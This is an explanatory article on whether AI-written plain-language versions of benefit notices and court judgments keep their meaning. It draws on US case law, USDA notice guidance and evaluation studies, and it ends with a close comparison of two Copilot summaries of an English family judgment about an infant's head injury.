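# Do AI-written plain-language versions of official decisions keep their meaning?

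## What official decisions contain and why they are being simplified

An official decision is a ruling by a court, tribunal or public authority that settles someone's rights, benefits or duties, such as a letter that stops a family's food benefits or a judgment about where a child will live. A plain-language version restates the decision more simply, and the reader gets it alongside the original or in its place. Officials, lawyers and charities have long written these versions by hand. Courts, benefit agencies and the people who receive decisions now also use language models to write them. Language models are AI systems that generate text from an instruction and any documents supplied with it.

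Many official decisions are hard to read, and agencies rarely have time to rewrite them one by one, so using AI to simplify them is attractive. But people act on the version they understand. If a model changes the outcome or a finding, omits the right of appeal, or adds a reason the decision maker never gave, readers may repay money they do not owe or miss a deadline.

### The parts of a decision

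Most official decisions contain six things. The outcome is what the decision maker grants, refuses or orders. The findings are the facts the decision maker accepted as true, and the reasons connect those facts to the outcome. The legal basis is the rule the decision maker applied. The date of effect is when the outcome begins to apply. The appeal notice explains how, where and by when the person can challenge the decision.

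Official decisions range from short benefit notices to long court judgments. One short notice comes from Rhode Island, where the Department of Human Services (DHS) decides who qualifies for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. *Give Them a Reason They Can Understand* (Pickering, 2016) reproduces the notice's central sentence with the personal details blacked out. *David v. Heckler* (1984), a long judgment from the U.S. District Court, E.D. New York, concerns letters about claims under Medicare, the federal insurance for older and disabled people.

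| Part | Benefit notice | Court judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The applicant does not qualify for help with Medicare premiums | The review letters violate due process and must change |
| Findings | The applicant has an income of a certain amount | Most recipients cannot understand the letters |
| Reasons | The income is above the limit | People cannot contest a refusal they cannot follow, and clearer letters would cost little |
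| Legal basis | A section of the DHS manual | The constitutional right to due process |
| Date of effect | June 5, 2015, on one reading | The judgment dates from July 11, 1984 |
| Appeal notice | State law allows thirty days | US federal judgments usually have none; the time limit is in the rules of procedure |

Even a one-sentence notice can be ambiguous. In the Rhode Island letter, the date comes straight after the income limit, and a reader cannot tell whether it applies to the limit or to the refusal. Anyone who restates the sentence has to choose one meaning or keep the ambiguity.

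The judgment is harder to restate because Chief Judge Jack Weinstein sets out the government's arguments before rejecting them, and at one point he accepts, for the sake of argument, that people need Medicare less than they need welfare. A careless summary can present either as the court's finding. The claimants won on the letters but lost on their complaints about hearing officers, who had no power to issue subpoenas and worked for the insurer. A summary that said only that the claimants won would be true but badly incomplete. Language models already restate judgments, including an English family judgment that has two AI versions.

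### Why the law requires notice and reasons

People can contest a decision only if they understand it. In American law, the duty to give them enough information to do so goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). In New York City, a caseworker who doubted that someone was still eligible for welfare would discuss it with them. If a supervisor agreed with the caseworker, the city sent the recipient a letter giving its reasons and allowing seven days to ask a higher official for a review. The recipient could write to that official but could not appear in person. The Court held that officials must offer a hearing before they stop welfare, because someone with no other means of support cannot wait for a later correction. It also held that the recipient must have "timely and adequate notice detailing the reasons for a proposed termination".

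The justices said the detail matters because recipients were arguing that the city had its facts wrong or had misapplied a rule to them, and nobody can argue either without knowing which facts and which rule the city used. After the hearing, the official must again state reasons and indicate the evidence, to show that the decision rests on what was presented there.

New York argued that quick terminations save money, since most recipients accept them without challenge. The Court gave this less weight than the recipient's need. Justice Hugo Black dissented, arguing that the majority was legislating and that governments would now have to keep paying people to whom they owed nothing. The Court found no constitutional fault in the city's practice of sending a letter and having a caseworker talk to the recipient personally. It thought this combination was probably the most effective way to reach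 recipients.

Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, on the right to good administration, similarly requires the EU's own institutions and agencies to give reasons for their decisions. A national benefit office must follow its country's administrative law instead.

The letters in *David v. Heckler* gave reasons that were hard to understand. Joseph David had sued in a Queens small claims court over Medicare payments for his wife, who had cancer, and the case grew into a class action for hundreds of thousands of older people. Group Health Incorporated, the private insurer that handled the claims for the government, had reviewed his claims and replied that it had paid them "correctly to the doctors' new and old profiles". The letter did not explain what a profile was, or why the insurer had allowed $472 of a $719 charge. Edward Fry, a readability expert, put the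 letter at about the reading level of a college senior. About 48 per cent of New Yorkers aged 65 and over had an eighth-grade education or less, and the court accepted that adults read two to three years below their schooling.

Some of the unexplained jargon hid important distinctions. Clerks reviewed claims in the "Medicare Department", while doctors reviewed them in the "Medical Department". A doctor's review suggested a close medical question and perhaps a case worth pursuing.

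Weinstein found two faults in the letters, and the difference between them matters for any rewriting. Most recipients could not read them, and even a good reader could not have checked the insurer's arithmetic, because the letters gave the final figure without the calculation. Of the insurer's 21,154 reviews in the first three quarters of 1983, 70 per cent ended at least partly in the patient's favour, yet patients asked for a review of only about 3 per cent of claims. The government answered that people appeal only the wrong decisions. The figures alone cannot show whether this was true, since nobody had sampled the unchallenged claims. Weinstein noted that the government had declined a chance to draw such a sample, and he also relied on the readability evidence and the claimants' testimony. He thought plain explanations would help regardless of the reader, because officials who must justify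 a figure in plain terms are less likely to be careless with it. The insurer had kept using a conversion factor of its own invention for years after federal staff first objected to it.

How much a letter must contain depends partly on what the recipient can do next. In *Adams v. Harris* (1981), however, a federal appeals court accepted similarly bare letters to Social Security claimants. Weinstein distinguished that case because those claimants could still get a fresh hearing before an administrative law judge and then go to court, while a claimant like David could go no further than a hearing officer employed by the insurer.

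### When the original is defective

Three decades later Pickering, then a law student, found much the same faults in Rhode Island's Medicaid notices. Through a public records request, she obtained sample notices and the template phrases DHS staff used to assemble them. Most of what she read did not give applicants a usable reason. Officials picked the samples because the department's computer system did not store sent letters, so her article cannot show how common bad notices were. It is still good evidence of the kinds of defect and of the stakes, since a year in a Rhode Island nursing home could cost more than $100,000.

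According to one notice, an applicant had not provided "sufficient verification about a bank account". The notice omitted the bank's name, the period in question and what would have been sufficient. Another notice found an applicant not "aged, or blind, or permanently disabled", citing a manual section for each category but including nothing about the applicant's circumstances. Rhode Island's supreme court had ruled against such general wording in 1993. Other notices gave an income total without a breakdown, so applicants could not spot a figure that a clerk had mistyped. Terms such as "flexible test of income" and "MA household" were not defined.

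A language model can help with the undefined terms, but it cannot itemise an income total from the letter alone, because the items are in the department's file. The bank-account notice is the riskiest to simplify. A model told to make it clearer might write that DHS wanted three months of statements, which sounds plausible and helpful but is not in the notice. That would be an unsupported reason, meaning a ground for the outcome that appears in the plain-language version but not in the decision. An accurate restatement has to stay vague, and the most useful addition is a note that the letter does not identify the account.

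An agency also cannot count on repairing a bare notice afterwards. In a 1995 case that Pickering discusses, a Rhode Island judge held that the document itself must contain the whole notice, so that the recipient does not have to look up regulations and apply them. Weinstein likewise rejected the argument that the insurer's telephone and walk-in service made up for its inadequate letters. An agency that relied on a chatbot to fill the gaps would probably meet the same objection.

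### Who writes the simpler version, and who checks it

If the authority issues the simpler version, its staff can check it against the case file before sending it, and the authority is responsible for mistakes. For example, according to a Civic Tech Field Guide listing last modified in December 2025, a US project will build AI tools that generate clear and legally compliant notices for SNAP, the federal food-benefit programme. It will start with New Mexico and Oregon, where it aims to improve on the manual updating of many notice types. If the tools work on templates, as the listing suggests, staff can check one text before it goes to thousands of households, but any error they miss will reach all of them. States can also compare the notices with the human-written examples in the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Model Notice Toolkit*.

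The Gates Foundation and Ballmer Group provide the money through the Center for Civic Futures, a nonprofit that helps governments adopt AI. The center received more than 400 responses to its first call and put $8.5 million into eight benefits projects over two years, as StateScoop reported in *Center for Civic Futures announces 8 projects to improve AI*. One of the eight will measure how well models answer questions about SNAP, which is a different skill from restating a letter in plain language. In April 2026 the center offered up to $10 million more, according to Route Fifty's *Nonprofit puts up $10M to help agencies test AI tools* (2026).

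Singapore's Small Claims Tribunals, where people argue their own cases over sums of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, or 30,000 if both sides agree, offer an AI tool that summarises each side's case and evidence, but not the tribunal's ruling. Magistrates got the tool in September 2025, and people representing themselves have had it since 2 December 2025, as the Singapore Judiciary announced in *Accessible justice in action* (2025). The judiciary built it with the legal AI company Harvey. In *New Generative AI-powered Case Summarisation Tool to Help Small Claims Tribunals Users*, it reported testing the tool extensively and designing it to avoid legal advice, but gave no error rates. In a small claim, the other party and the magistrate know the documents and can object to a bad summary, whereas someone who receives a final decision by post has no one in that position to catch errors in a simplified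 version.

The Dutch judiciary's AI strategy of January 2025, De Rechtspraak's *Verantwoord en innovatief* (2025), lists automatic summaries of rulings as an opportunity to improve contact with the public. The summaries would be written at B1, the intermediate level on the European scale of language ability. The judiciary then chose three AI applications from more than 40 requests, and the summaries were not among them. One of the three, an internal assistant called RechtspraakGPT with a launch date of 10 December 2025, could in principle produce such summaries, since staff may use it to rewrite texts at B1, but they may not put case documents into it. Dutch courts in principle keep case files in-house, and De Rechtspraak conceded in 2025 that it could not yet meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses, which include helping judges to interpret facts and law.

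When a third party's app simplifies a letter, it changes who checks the simplified version. The company has the letter but not the case file, so it cannot know whether the letter is right. Propel, whose users are SNAP recipients, described a prototype in an undated article, *Using AI to help SNAP recipients make sense of "notices"*. The prototype ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with instructions to use sixth-grade language and to explain how important the notice was and what the reader had to do. Given a letter about a missed interview, it picked out the one paragraph that mattered and added the telephone number from the top of the page.

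Another test result deserves more doubt than Propel gave it. A user had asked whether a termination letter left the June and July benefits in place. The prototype answered that both months would come as scheduled, although it had found in the letter only that benefits would continue for "a certain number of months". It added that the user would "likely" be able to appeal, which understates a right that readers can lose if they don't know about it. Propel counted the result as an early success, but it had not released the tool to recipients and was showing it to SNAP specialists first. The company also recognised that a filter could remove standard wording that few people need but some need badly, and it was considering a second model call to confirm that every statement in the output appears in the notice.

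When recipients paste a letter into a general chatbot, nobody else checks the answer, and they asked because they could not follow the letter. The authority does not know that the chatbot's version exists. People also post their notices on Reddit and Facebook and ask for help, which is an older form of the same habit. One person had a letter that approved an application and set the benefit at $0. Both were correct, because the household was just under the income limit and the formula came out at zero. On a public forum, other people can at least correct a wrong answer. In *Towards Clear, Simple, and Inclusive Legal Language*, Zimina-Poirot, Gledhill and Bouyé (2025) ask how the original writers can keep any control over text that chatbots generate on the spot, and whether readers will be able to tell it from text that a person has reviewed.

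### Summarising, simplifying and explaining

What goes missing also depends on the task the model was given, and people use "simplify" for several tasks. A summary leaves things out. Simplifying, in the strict sense, keeps the content and changes the words and sentences. An explanation adds material so that the reader can understand the decision or act on it. Zimina-Poirot and colleagues distinguish summary from simplification by purpose. A summary may drop details but keeps the function of the source, while simplification, in their wider sense, changes the function because the reader now wants advice or an answer. They argue that models summarise well but handle the change of function poorly because they lack access to the reader's goals. Their paper relies on selected examples from tools available by early 2025, so it supports the distinction better than it supports any claim about how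 often current models fail.

Joseph David's letter shows the difference. A summary such as "we checked your claims and owe you nothing more" would omit the only trace of a reason, the doctors' profiles. A simplified version could keep every statement but replace "Medicare Department" with "our staff", removing the only clue that no doctor had looked at his claims. An explanation would have to cover what a profile is and how it produced the sum. A model would draw on general knowledge of Medicare for that, and the explanation could be wrong even if the knowledge was correct. David had paid $320 for the anaesthesia alone, and the allowance for it was calculated as $208, then $225.88, then $265.60 at successive stages of the case, each time by a different method. He could not have learned from a general account of the rules which method produced the figure in his letter.

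## Listing what the plain version must carry over

Anyone judging a plain-language version of a letter like David's first needs a list of the letter's content units. A content unit is one separate thing the reader should learn from the decision, such as an amount, a date, a reason or a deadline. A critical unit is a content unit that, if left out or changed, could cause the reader to lose a right or money, or miss a deadline.

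### An invented notice and its ten units

Here is an invented SNAP notice, dated 2 March.

> Effective 1 April, your household's monthly SNAP allotment will decrease from $291 to $168. You reported that your household's earnings have risen to $1,450 a month, and program rules count earnings as income. You have the right to request a fair hearing within 90 days of the date of this notice. If you request it before 1 April, your allotment will remain $291 until the hearing official decides. If the official upholds the reduction, you may have to repay the difference. Send your request to the Office of Hearings, Room 4, County Building. County Legal Aid gives free help.

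| | Content unit | Critical? | What the reader could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The benefit goes down but does not end | Yes | Food money, if they think it has ended and stop using the card |
| 2 | It goes from $291 to $168 a month | Yes | The chance to spot an underpayment |
| 3 | The change starts on 1 April | Yes | April's budget |
| 4 | The reason is that reported earnings rose to $1,450 a month | Yes | The chance to notice that the figure is wrong |
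| 5 | A rule counts earnings as income | No | Little, since they can appeal without it |
| 6 | They have a right to a hearing | Yes | The hearing |
| 7 | They must ask within 90 days, so by 31 May | Yes | The hearing, by asking too late |
| 8 | The $291 continues if they ask before 1 April | Yes | $123 a month while they wait |
| 9 | They may have to repay it if the appeal fails | Yes | Money they did not expect to owe |
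| 10 | Where to ask, and where to get free help | Yes | The hearing, or help with it |

A piece of information gets its own row if a rewriter could get it wrong while getting everything else right. The first sentence of the notice fills three rows because a version could give the right amounts but the wrong month. A condition stays in the same row as what it limits, so "before 1 April" goes in the row with the $291.

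Some rows hold two values, and a checker has to find both. Items with several values are common in legal material. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) evaluated AI summaries of civil rights lawsuits, and 76 per cent of the items on its checklist had more than one value. The evaluation gave partial credit for a partial answer, which is reasonable for a summary of a lawsuit, but a critical unit needs all its values.

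The list should give time limits exactly. "Within three months" looks like a harmless way to say 90 days, but it would take this reader to 2 June, two days too late. "By 1 April" instead of "before 1 April" is one day too late to keep the $291. The invented notice leaves the reader to count the 90 days, whereas the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *NOAA for Termination*, a model letter for states to adapt, has a space for the calendar date. (It also has a separate time limit for disputes about current benefits, which the invented notice omits to keep the list short.)

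Whether the row about the rule is critical is debatable. In *Goldberg*, the Supreme Court thought recipients needed to know which rule officials had applied. Here the household can request a hearing and keep the $291 without knowing the rule, and nobody is likely to dispute that earnings are income. The row would be critical in a decision that depended on which rule applied.

### Starting from an existing checklist

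The rules governing a notice can provide a starting list. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 273.13* (2025), a notice that cuts or ends SNAP benefits is adequate if it explains, in easily understandable language, the proposed action, the reason for it, the right to a hearing, the availability of continued benefits, and the household's liability for those benefits if it loses the hearing. The notice must also give a telephone number and mention any free legal representation available. Each of these items is a strong candidate for a critical unit.

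In a 2014 memo to its regional directors, *Best Practices in Developing Effective Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Client Notices*, the USDA Food and Nutrition Service attributed almost 25 per cent of states' error rates in denial and termination cases to notices that were never sent or were wrong, unclear or incomplete.

The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Guide to Improving Notices of Adverse Action (NOAAs)* (2014) came out four months later. It ends with a scorecard of 34 questions about a notice, which staff answer with Yes, Somewhat or No. Twenty-five concern clarity, layout, type and wording. The other nine concern required or recommended content, though two of those repeat earlier questions.

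Someone using the scorecard to make the list would find most of the ten units. It has questions about the action, the reason, the right to a hearing and how to ask for one, continued benefits, repayment and free legal help. It has no question about the old and new amounts, the date the change starts or the hearing deadline. The missing deadline looks like an oversight, since the guide's advice on hearing sections includes "by when", but staff who only fill in the scorecard could miss it. The guide's own sample reduction notice gives both amounts but no start date, and it could still earn a Yes for explaining the action.

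For AI versions the bigger gap is that none of the 34 questions involves comparing the notice with another text. Suppose a model restated the invented notice as "We are ending your SNAP benefits on 1 May because you did not tell us about your job." The action and the reason are both easy to understand, so both would score Yes. The gap is understandable, because the agency wrote the guide for state staff who are revising their own letters and have the case file. The guide tells them to make sure that shorter sentences keep their meaning, but it has no step for checking that they do. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service now offers separate review checklists for particular kinds of notice, such as denials, so staff can at least start from the right form.

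A general checklist will also miss facts that matter only in a particular case. Dou and colleagues used a list of 26 items that legal experts had designed for lawsuits, but 78 per cent of the expert-written case summaries included facts that fitted none of the items, with an average of 6.8 such facts. One example was a statement that the case was closed, which a party to the case would want to know. Benefit letters are more uniform than lawsuits, so a checklist would probably miss less in them. Someone still has to read the whole decision after filling in the checklist and add anything the checklist missed.

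### Why the list comes from the decision, and comes first

The list matters because models are bad at finding omissions by comparing the plain version directly with the decision, at least in one pass. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of comparison on AI-written medical notes, using 500 pairs that were identical except for one planted error. In 298 pairs a fact from the consultation was missing, and in the other 202 something was added or altered. A second model then scored each note against the transcript. Across eight ways of setting up this AI judge, it scored the flawed note below the intact one 79 to 94 per cent of the time when something was added or altered, but only 50 to 63 per cent of the time when something was missing. Guessing would give 50. The paper's explanation is that an omission leaves no text for the judge to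 point to.

The judge did better when a model first listed the facts in the transcript, without seeing the note, and a model then looked for each fact in the note. On held-out pairs, this raised the result for omissions to 79 per cent, against 53 to 65 per cent for the best one-pass judge. But the one-pass judges ran with their reasoning switched off, which probably lowered their results. Even the better of the two list-based methods flagged only 37 per cent of the notes with an omission when it had no intact version to compare them with.

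Human reviewers may not share the weakness. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as errors. But they caught only a quarter to a third of each, so human reviewers have reason to use a list too.

Omissions were hardest to detect when the same fact survived elsewhere in the note. In the invented notice, for example, 1 April is both the day the benefit falls and the cut-off for keeping the $291. A plain version could keep the first use and drop the second, and anyone searching the text for "1 April" would find it and miss the omission. The list therefore has to record what each date is for, as well as the date itself.

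An existing summary is a poor source for the list, even if a professional wrote it. Fox and colleagues compared 98 notes by clinicians with transcripts of the same consultations, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. The notes averaged 10.7 in one collection and 7.1 in the other. If a court's press office has already summarised a judgment, the list should still come from the judgment.

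The order matters because people adopt what they have just seen. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers label quotations from community conversations, mostly about vaccines, by theme. When the workers saw no suggestions, their majority choices matched 40 per cent of GPT-4's labels. When they saw GPT-4's labels first, the match rose to between 81 and 87 per cent, even when they were told that the suggestions came from AI. The suggestions made them more confident but no faster. When the researchers graded GPT-4 against the labels it had influenced, its average score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 out of 1.

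Someone who reads the AI version first is likely to repeat the pattern, listing what that version contains and then finding that it covers everything on the list. The experiment used non-experts and themes that are partly a matter of opinion, and there is less room for influence when the item to list is a dollar amount. The risk is greater when listing reasons or deciding which units are critical.

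Models have a similar problem. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that a model scoring a text is less independent when it is given earlier scores. A model that drafts the list should therefore receive only the decision. A model can draft the list well. In Fox and colleagues' tests, a model recovered 646 of the 650 facts that human authors had written down for the same consultations, although this counts only the 27 lists out of 30 that passed an automated check. The person who approves a drafted list should read the decision before the draft, for the same reason that the list comes before the AI version.

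### Conditions, doubts and open questions

When listing what the plain version must carry over, small words that limit a statement are easier to miss than amounts and dates. In *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025), models translated legal rules into formal logic. With an early prompt, a model took a rule that allows a complaint to be closed once the consumer consents and wrote it as a duty to close the complaint. Later prompts did not produce that error. Another mistake was joining conditions with "and" where the law had "or", which can take a right away from someone who meets only one of them.

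The plain version of the invented notice must keep the "may" in "you may have to repay the difference". If a rewriter changes it to "will", a family with a good case could be too frightened to keep the $291. If the rewriter drops the sentence, a family with a weak case could end up with a debt they had no warning of. Even official samples differ. The 2014 guide's sample letter has "must be paid back", while the later model letter has "may have to pay". So the list-maker should copy the word from the decision at hand, not from memory or a template.

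Passages about hearings contain many conditions. The guide criticises a 61-word sentence from a real notice about benefits during an appeal. To keep their benefits, readers must already be receiving them and must ask by a certain date. Benefits then continue at the same level until the appeal ends or the current period of eligibility runs out, whichever comes first, unless the reader ticks a box to refuse them. The summary "You will keep your benefits while you appeal" omits these conditions and could leave someone without food money halfway through an appeal. The guide recommends putting the consequence first and listing the conditions after it, which makes the passage easier to read without losing any of them.

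Uncertain statements also tend to become definite when they are retold. Fox and colleagues found that this was the most common fault in the clinicians' notes after missing facts and plain errors. One doctor's "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

The burden of proof, the duty to prove a point, needs its own unit when the outcome depends on it. "You have not shown that you pay rent" and "you do not pay rent" may lead to the same benefit, but a reader can answer the first with a receipt, while the second is a finding of fact and close to an accusation. The Rhode Island notice about the bank account was of the first kind, because officials had found only that the papers were insufficient, not that the applicant was hiding money. Similarly, if an agency has to prove fraud and fails, the decision may not amount to a finding that the claimant was honest.

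Decision makers also leave questions open on purpose. For example, a tribunal might cancel a demand for repayment because the agency sent it to the wrong address, and add that it need not decide whether there was an overpayment. It would be natural to simplify this to "The tribunal found that you do not owe the money", but that would be dangerous because the agency might be free to send a correct demand next month. The critical content unit is "the tribunal did not decide whether you were overpaid". It can look like padding to a model or a person trying to be brief, because nothing happens as a result of it.

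### Legal words with a different everyday meaning

Simplifying usually means replacing rare words with common ones, and in law the common word may mean something else. Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025), in *JUDGEBERT*, give the example of "automobile" and "vehicle", which many people use interchangeably. In Quebec law, a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile, because an automobile cannot run on human power. An insurance clause that covers automobiles would therefore cover a good deal more if it said "vehicles" instead. Beauchemin and colleagues define legal meaning by how well a text conveys the legal details and exceptions without misrepresenting the law.

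In contract law, "consideration" means what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise, but in ordinary English it means something closer to thoughtfulness. *TransLaw* (2025), on machine translation of Hong Kong judgments, handles such terms in a separate first step. A model picks out the legal terms, looks them up in the Department of Justice's glossaries and chooses the sense that applies. The same step would suit simplification.

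Some changes of meaning in benefit letters are less obvious. The guide's sample letters define a household as the people who live with you and who buy and prepare food with you. The simpler word "family" would wrongly include a daughter who lives in another city and leave out a flatmate who shares the cooking. The guide itself suggests replacing "resources" with cash on hand or in checking and savings accounts, which would mislead someone with shares or bonds if the programme counts those. Replacing "hearing" with "review" is also risky, because the two were separate steps under the Medicare scheme in David's case.

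For each such term, the list should give the term, its meaning in this decision and any tempting replacement that a rewriter must avoid. The guide recommends keeping words that have no simple substitute and adding a short definition. A consistency check can miss a wrong word if the text uses it throughout. Beauchemin and colleagues counted it as a consistency error when a text switched between "automobile" and "vehicle", but not when it used "vehicle" every time.

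### What can go, and who decides

The USDA memo advises states to leave out legal citations, lists of possible reasons that do not apply to the household, and the full income calculation. Staff can mistype a citation, few readers look one up, and a long calculation can lead to errors and confusion. Almost any plain-language version can omit the reasons that do not apply, because the real reason is then easier to find.

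Whether a plain-language version must include citations depends on the programme. For Medicaid, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Content of notice* requires a notice to state the specific regulations that support the action and the date the action takes effect. A plain-language version can omit the citation only if it accompanies the notice rather than replacing it.

The advice on calculations is harder to accept. Judge Weinstein and Pickering both objected to bare totals that readers could not check. Propel thinks calculation notices are especially worth explaining, because a reader who spots a wrong income figure or a missing deduction can get the benefit raised. A sensible compromise is to drop the arithmetic, keep the figures that came from the household, such as the $1,450, and say where to find the full calculation.

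One person's overall impression should not settle what is critical. In Beauchemin and colleagues' study, five law students rated how well 297 simplified insurance sentences preserved legal meaning, on a scale from one to ten. Their agreement was 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They saw each sentence without the rest of the contract, which probably made agreement harder. Raters seem to agree more when they answer narrower questions using written rules. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade how serious each missing fact was, agreement was 0.18 without written criteria and 0.66 with them, although one of the models and the set of facts also changed between the two runs. Two clinicians who later applied the same criteria never differed from the existing grades by more than one step.

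This suggests that an agency should first write down its test (if this were left out, could the reader lose a right or money, or miss a deadline?) and have two people apply it separately. Fox and colleagues used the lower grade when their two graders disagreed, a cautious choice for a benchmark. When an agency's two reviewers disagree, it should treat the unit as critical.

At least one of the two people should come from outside the agency. Programme staff know the rules, and the agency's lawyers know which sentences a statute or a court settlement requires. Legal aid workers know which lines clients end up needing, and the memo encourages states to involve advocacy groups when they redesign notices. Recipients in a focus group can point out what confuses them, but they may not know how a missing line could have harmed them. This is a lot of work for one letter but very little for a template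 that is used many times. A company whose app simplifies letters from many agencies has to make the same choices in advance, and for SNAP letters it should keep at least everything on the federal list of required contents.

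## A court judgment compared with its two AI versions

A court judgment is far longer than a benefit notice, and the points that matter most to the family may be dozens of paragraphs apart. In the English case *Re B* (Hesford, 2026), the judge published the judgment with two plain-language versions that Microsoft Copilot had made from it, so they can be compared in full. The judge had to decide how a baby girl, known as B, suffered a serious head injury while living with her parents.

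The council had applied to the Family Court at Chester and Crewe for a care order, which would put B in the council's care. Both parents have learning difficulties. An assessment put the mother's reading comprehension at about the level of an 11-year-old and the father's at the level of a child aged between seven and a half and eight (paragraph 13). Each had an intermediary, someone who helps a vulnerable person follow and take part in a hearing.

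The judge prompted the secure Copilot tool on the judges' own network to simplify and summarise the judgment. One version is a story in short paragraphs, and the other is a set of bullet points with emoji. According to a note at the head of the judgment, Copilot produced both "wholly" from the full text, and the advocates agreed to their inclusion. The note does not give the prompts or name anyone who checked the results.

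The comparison below covers a single case, and one reader made it from the published text. Someone who attended the hearing might rank the differences in another order.

### What both versions kept

Copilot got the central findings right. In both versions, one of the parents caused the injury, the judge cannot tell which, she did not find that anyone did it on purpose, and the court still has to decide where B will live. A careless summary could easily have implied that the father was responsible, because he had been alone with B for about 20 minutes on the morning in question and the judge thought it unlikely that the mother was responsible (125).

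Both versions also keep the legal phrase "pool of possible perpetrators" and explain it. In its commentary of 22 May 2026, the Transparency Project, a charity that works to make family justice clearer, found the phrase a little wordy but thought it would help the parents understand what their lawyers were talking about. Copilot was also fair about the parents' honesty. Both versions attribute the parents' confused answers to their difficulties with memory and understanding, as the judge did for most of the inconsistencies.

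The table lists the units that look critical for these two readers, with the paragraph of the judgment where each appears.

| Content unit | Paragraph | Prose version | Bullet version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parent caused the injury | 112 | Kept | Kept |
| The judge cannot tell which parent | 112, 141 | Kept | Kept |
| The injury was not deliberate | 116, 141 | Kept as "not proved" | Kept as "not proved" |
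| Someone handled B with less than reasonable care | 112 | Given a different reason | Kept without the reason |
| There is no evidence of domestic abuse | 135 | Weakened | Weakened |
| The father's contact with B is on hold | 11 | Wrong | Wrong |
| The legal threshold for a care order is met | 142 | Missing | Missing |
| The council plans adoption | 15 | Missing | Missing |
| The responsible parent has probably not given a full account | 116 | Missing | Missing |
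| The court will decide B's future next | 143 | Kept | Kept |

### Findings that changed

In the prose version, the court "could not be sure" that either parent meant to hurt B. A jury in an English criminal trial has to be "sure" before it convicts. Hesford used the civil test, the balance of probabilities (141), which requires only that something is more likely than not. The prose version gives that test correctly near the end, but a reader has to connect two passages several headings apart, and both parents' working memory is in the lowest one per cent.

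The two tests leave different impressions of the parents. If a court merely could not be sure that they acted on purpose, they may well have done so. The actual finding leaves much less suspicion, because the case law that the judge quotes requires a court to completely disregard an allegation that the council fails to prove (54).

In paragraph 116 the judge was satisfied that the injuries were not deliberate and did not come from any loss of control. This went further in the parents' favour than paragraphs 112 and 141, where she wrote only that she was not satisfied that the injuries were deliberate. Copilot followed the weaker wording, which is defensible because it is also the wording of her conclusion. But the choice was the judge's to make, and software can help find such mismatches. According to the Transparency Project, Sir Colin Birss, the Chancellor of the High Court, asks Copilot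 to look for inconsistencies in his own finished judgments.

The weaker wording could harm the father most. He had admitted throwing a shoe and damaging walls and a phone in the past (105), so a finding that nobody lost control matters to him. In the prose version the judge "did not find" anger or loss of control, and the bullet version mentions neither.

The most damaging change is to the reason B's care fell short. In the prose version, the reason is that a serious event "was not properly recognised or dealt with". The judge instead found, given the force involved, that B was injured while a parent was handling B with less than reasonable care (112). She considered separately whether either parent had failed to protect B, and declined to make that finding because she was not satisfied that either had known enough about the risk (134).

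Copilot's sentence moves the blame from something one parent did to something both failed to notice. The mother, who probably did not cause the injury, would conclude from this sentence that the judge had faulted her for not recognising it. In a passage that Hesford quotes, the Court of Appeal warned that a finding like this, of failure to protect, can lead a court to keep a child away even from a parent it has cleared of causing any injury (62).

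The judge did call the delay in getting medical help inappropriate (134), and she found it "troublesome and concerning" that the mother had not gone to check on B during 20 minutes of unusual crying (120). But Copilot presented these criticisms as the reason for a finding that did not rest on them. The error is hard to spot because both halves of Copilot's sentence resemble something in the judgment. The bullet version has only "The care at that time was not good enough", which is less informative but safer.

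A little further on, the prose version errs in the parents' favour with the statement that the injury "may have" happened in a careless or accidental way. The judge left open how the injury happened, including the chance of an unusual accident, but she found that the handling fell short. A parent could take the sentence to mean that perhaps nobody was at fault, and then be shocked at the next hearing, when everyone else treats the fault as settled.

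The council also alleged domestic abuse, relying on a push four years earlier, a thrown shoe three years earlier and the father's occasional shouting. The judge found "simply no evidence" to support the allegation and thought the word "volatile" was an overstatement (135). According to the prose version, there was not enough evidence to prove "serious domestic abuse", and according to the bullets, there was no "strong proof". Both phrases imply that there was some evidence. "Serious" also leaves open the possibility of milder abuse, and "strong" suggests a higher standard of proof than the council had to meet.

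The prose version then adds that these matters may come up again when the court decides B's future. That is true of the condition of the home, which the judge put off to the next stage together with the neglect allegation (136), but she rejected the abuse allegation. Parents who had won on this point could think it was still undecided, and might be needlessly defensive with the next social worker who asked about their relationship. But saying only that there was "no evidence" might puzzle a father who had admitted throwing the shoe. Two sentences would have avoided both problems: "The council said there was domestic abuse. The judge did not agree."

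The bullet version makes the opposite error on neglect. The prose version correctly reports that the court made no finding at this stage, but the bullets say there was no "strong proof", which makes it look as if the court had partly answered a question it postponed.

The bullet version also lists, among the things the judge did not find, "That either parent was definitely guilty". Family courts do not decide guilt. The police had arrested both parents (9) and later bailed them (29), and the judgment does not record how that investigation ended. A parent could take the line to mean that the criminal case was over, or to suggest that the judge thought them probably guilty. An intermediary could quickly clear this up if the parent mentioned it.

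Some of the errors concern simple facts. Both versions state that B has contact with her parents, but the father's contact is on hold while he is under investigation on a separate matter (11). He has presumably heard this from his solicitor, but with his memory he could take the statement to mean that visits had started again, and be turned away when he tried to arrange one. There is good reason to leave the investigation out of a document that may lie around the house, but "B sees her mum" would have been accurate without mentioning it.

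In the prose version, the parents delayed going to hospital although B already had swelling and had vomited. By the mother's account, she noticed the swelling when B woke from a nap, and they were at the hospital that afternoon (78). The delay the judge criticised came after the unusual crying, a red mark and the vomiting (133). The passage describes what worried the professionals, but it presents the earlier swelling as fact and makes it look as though the mother saw it and did nothing.

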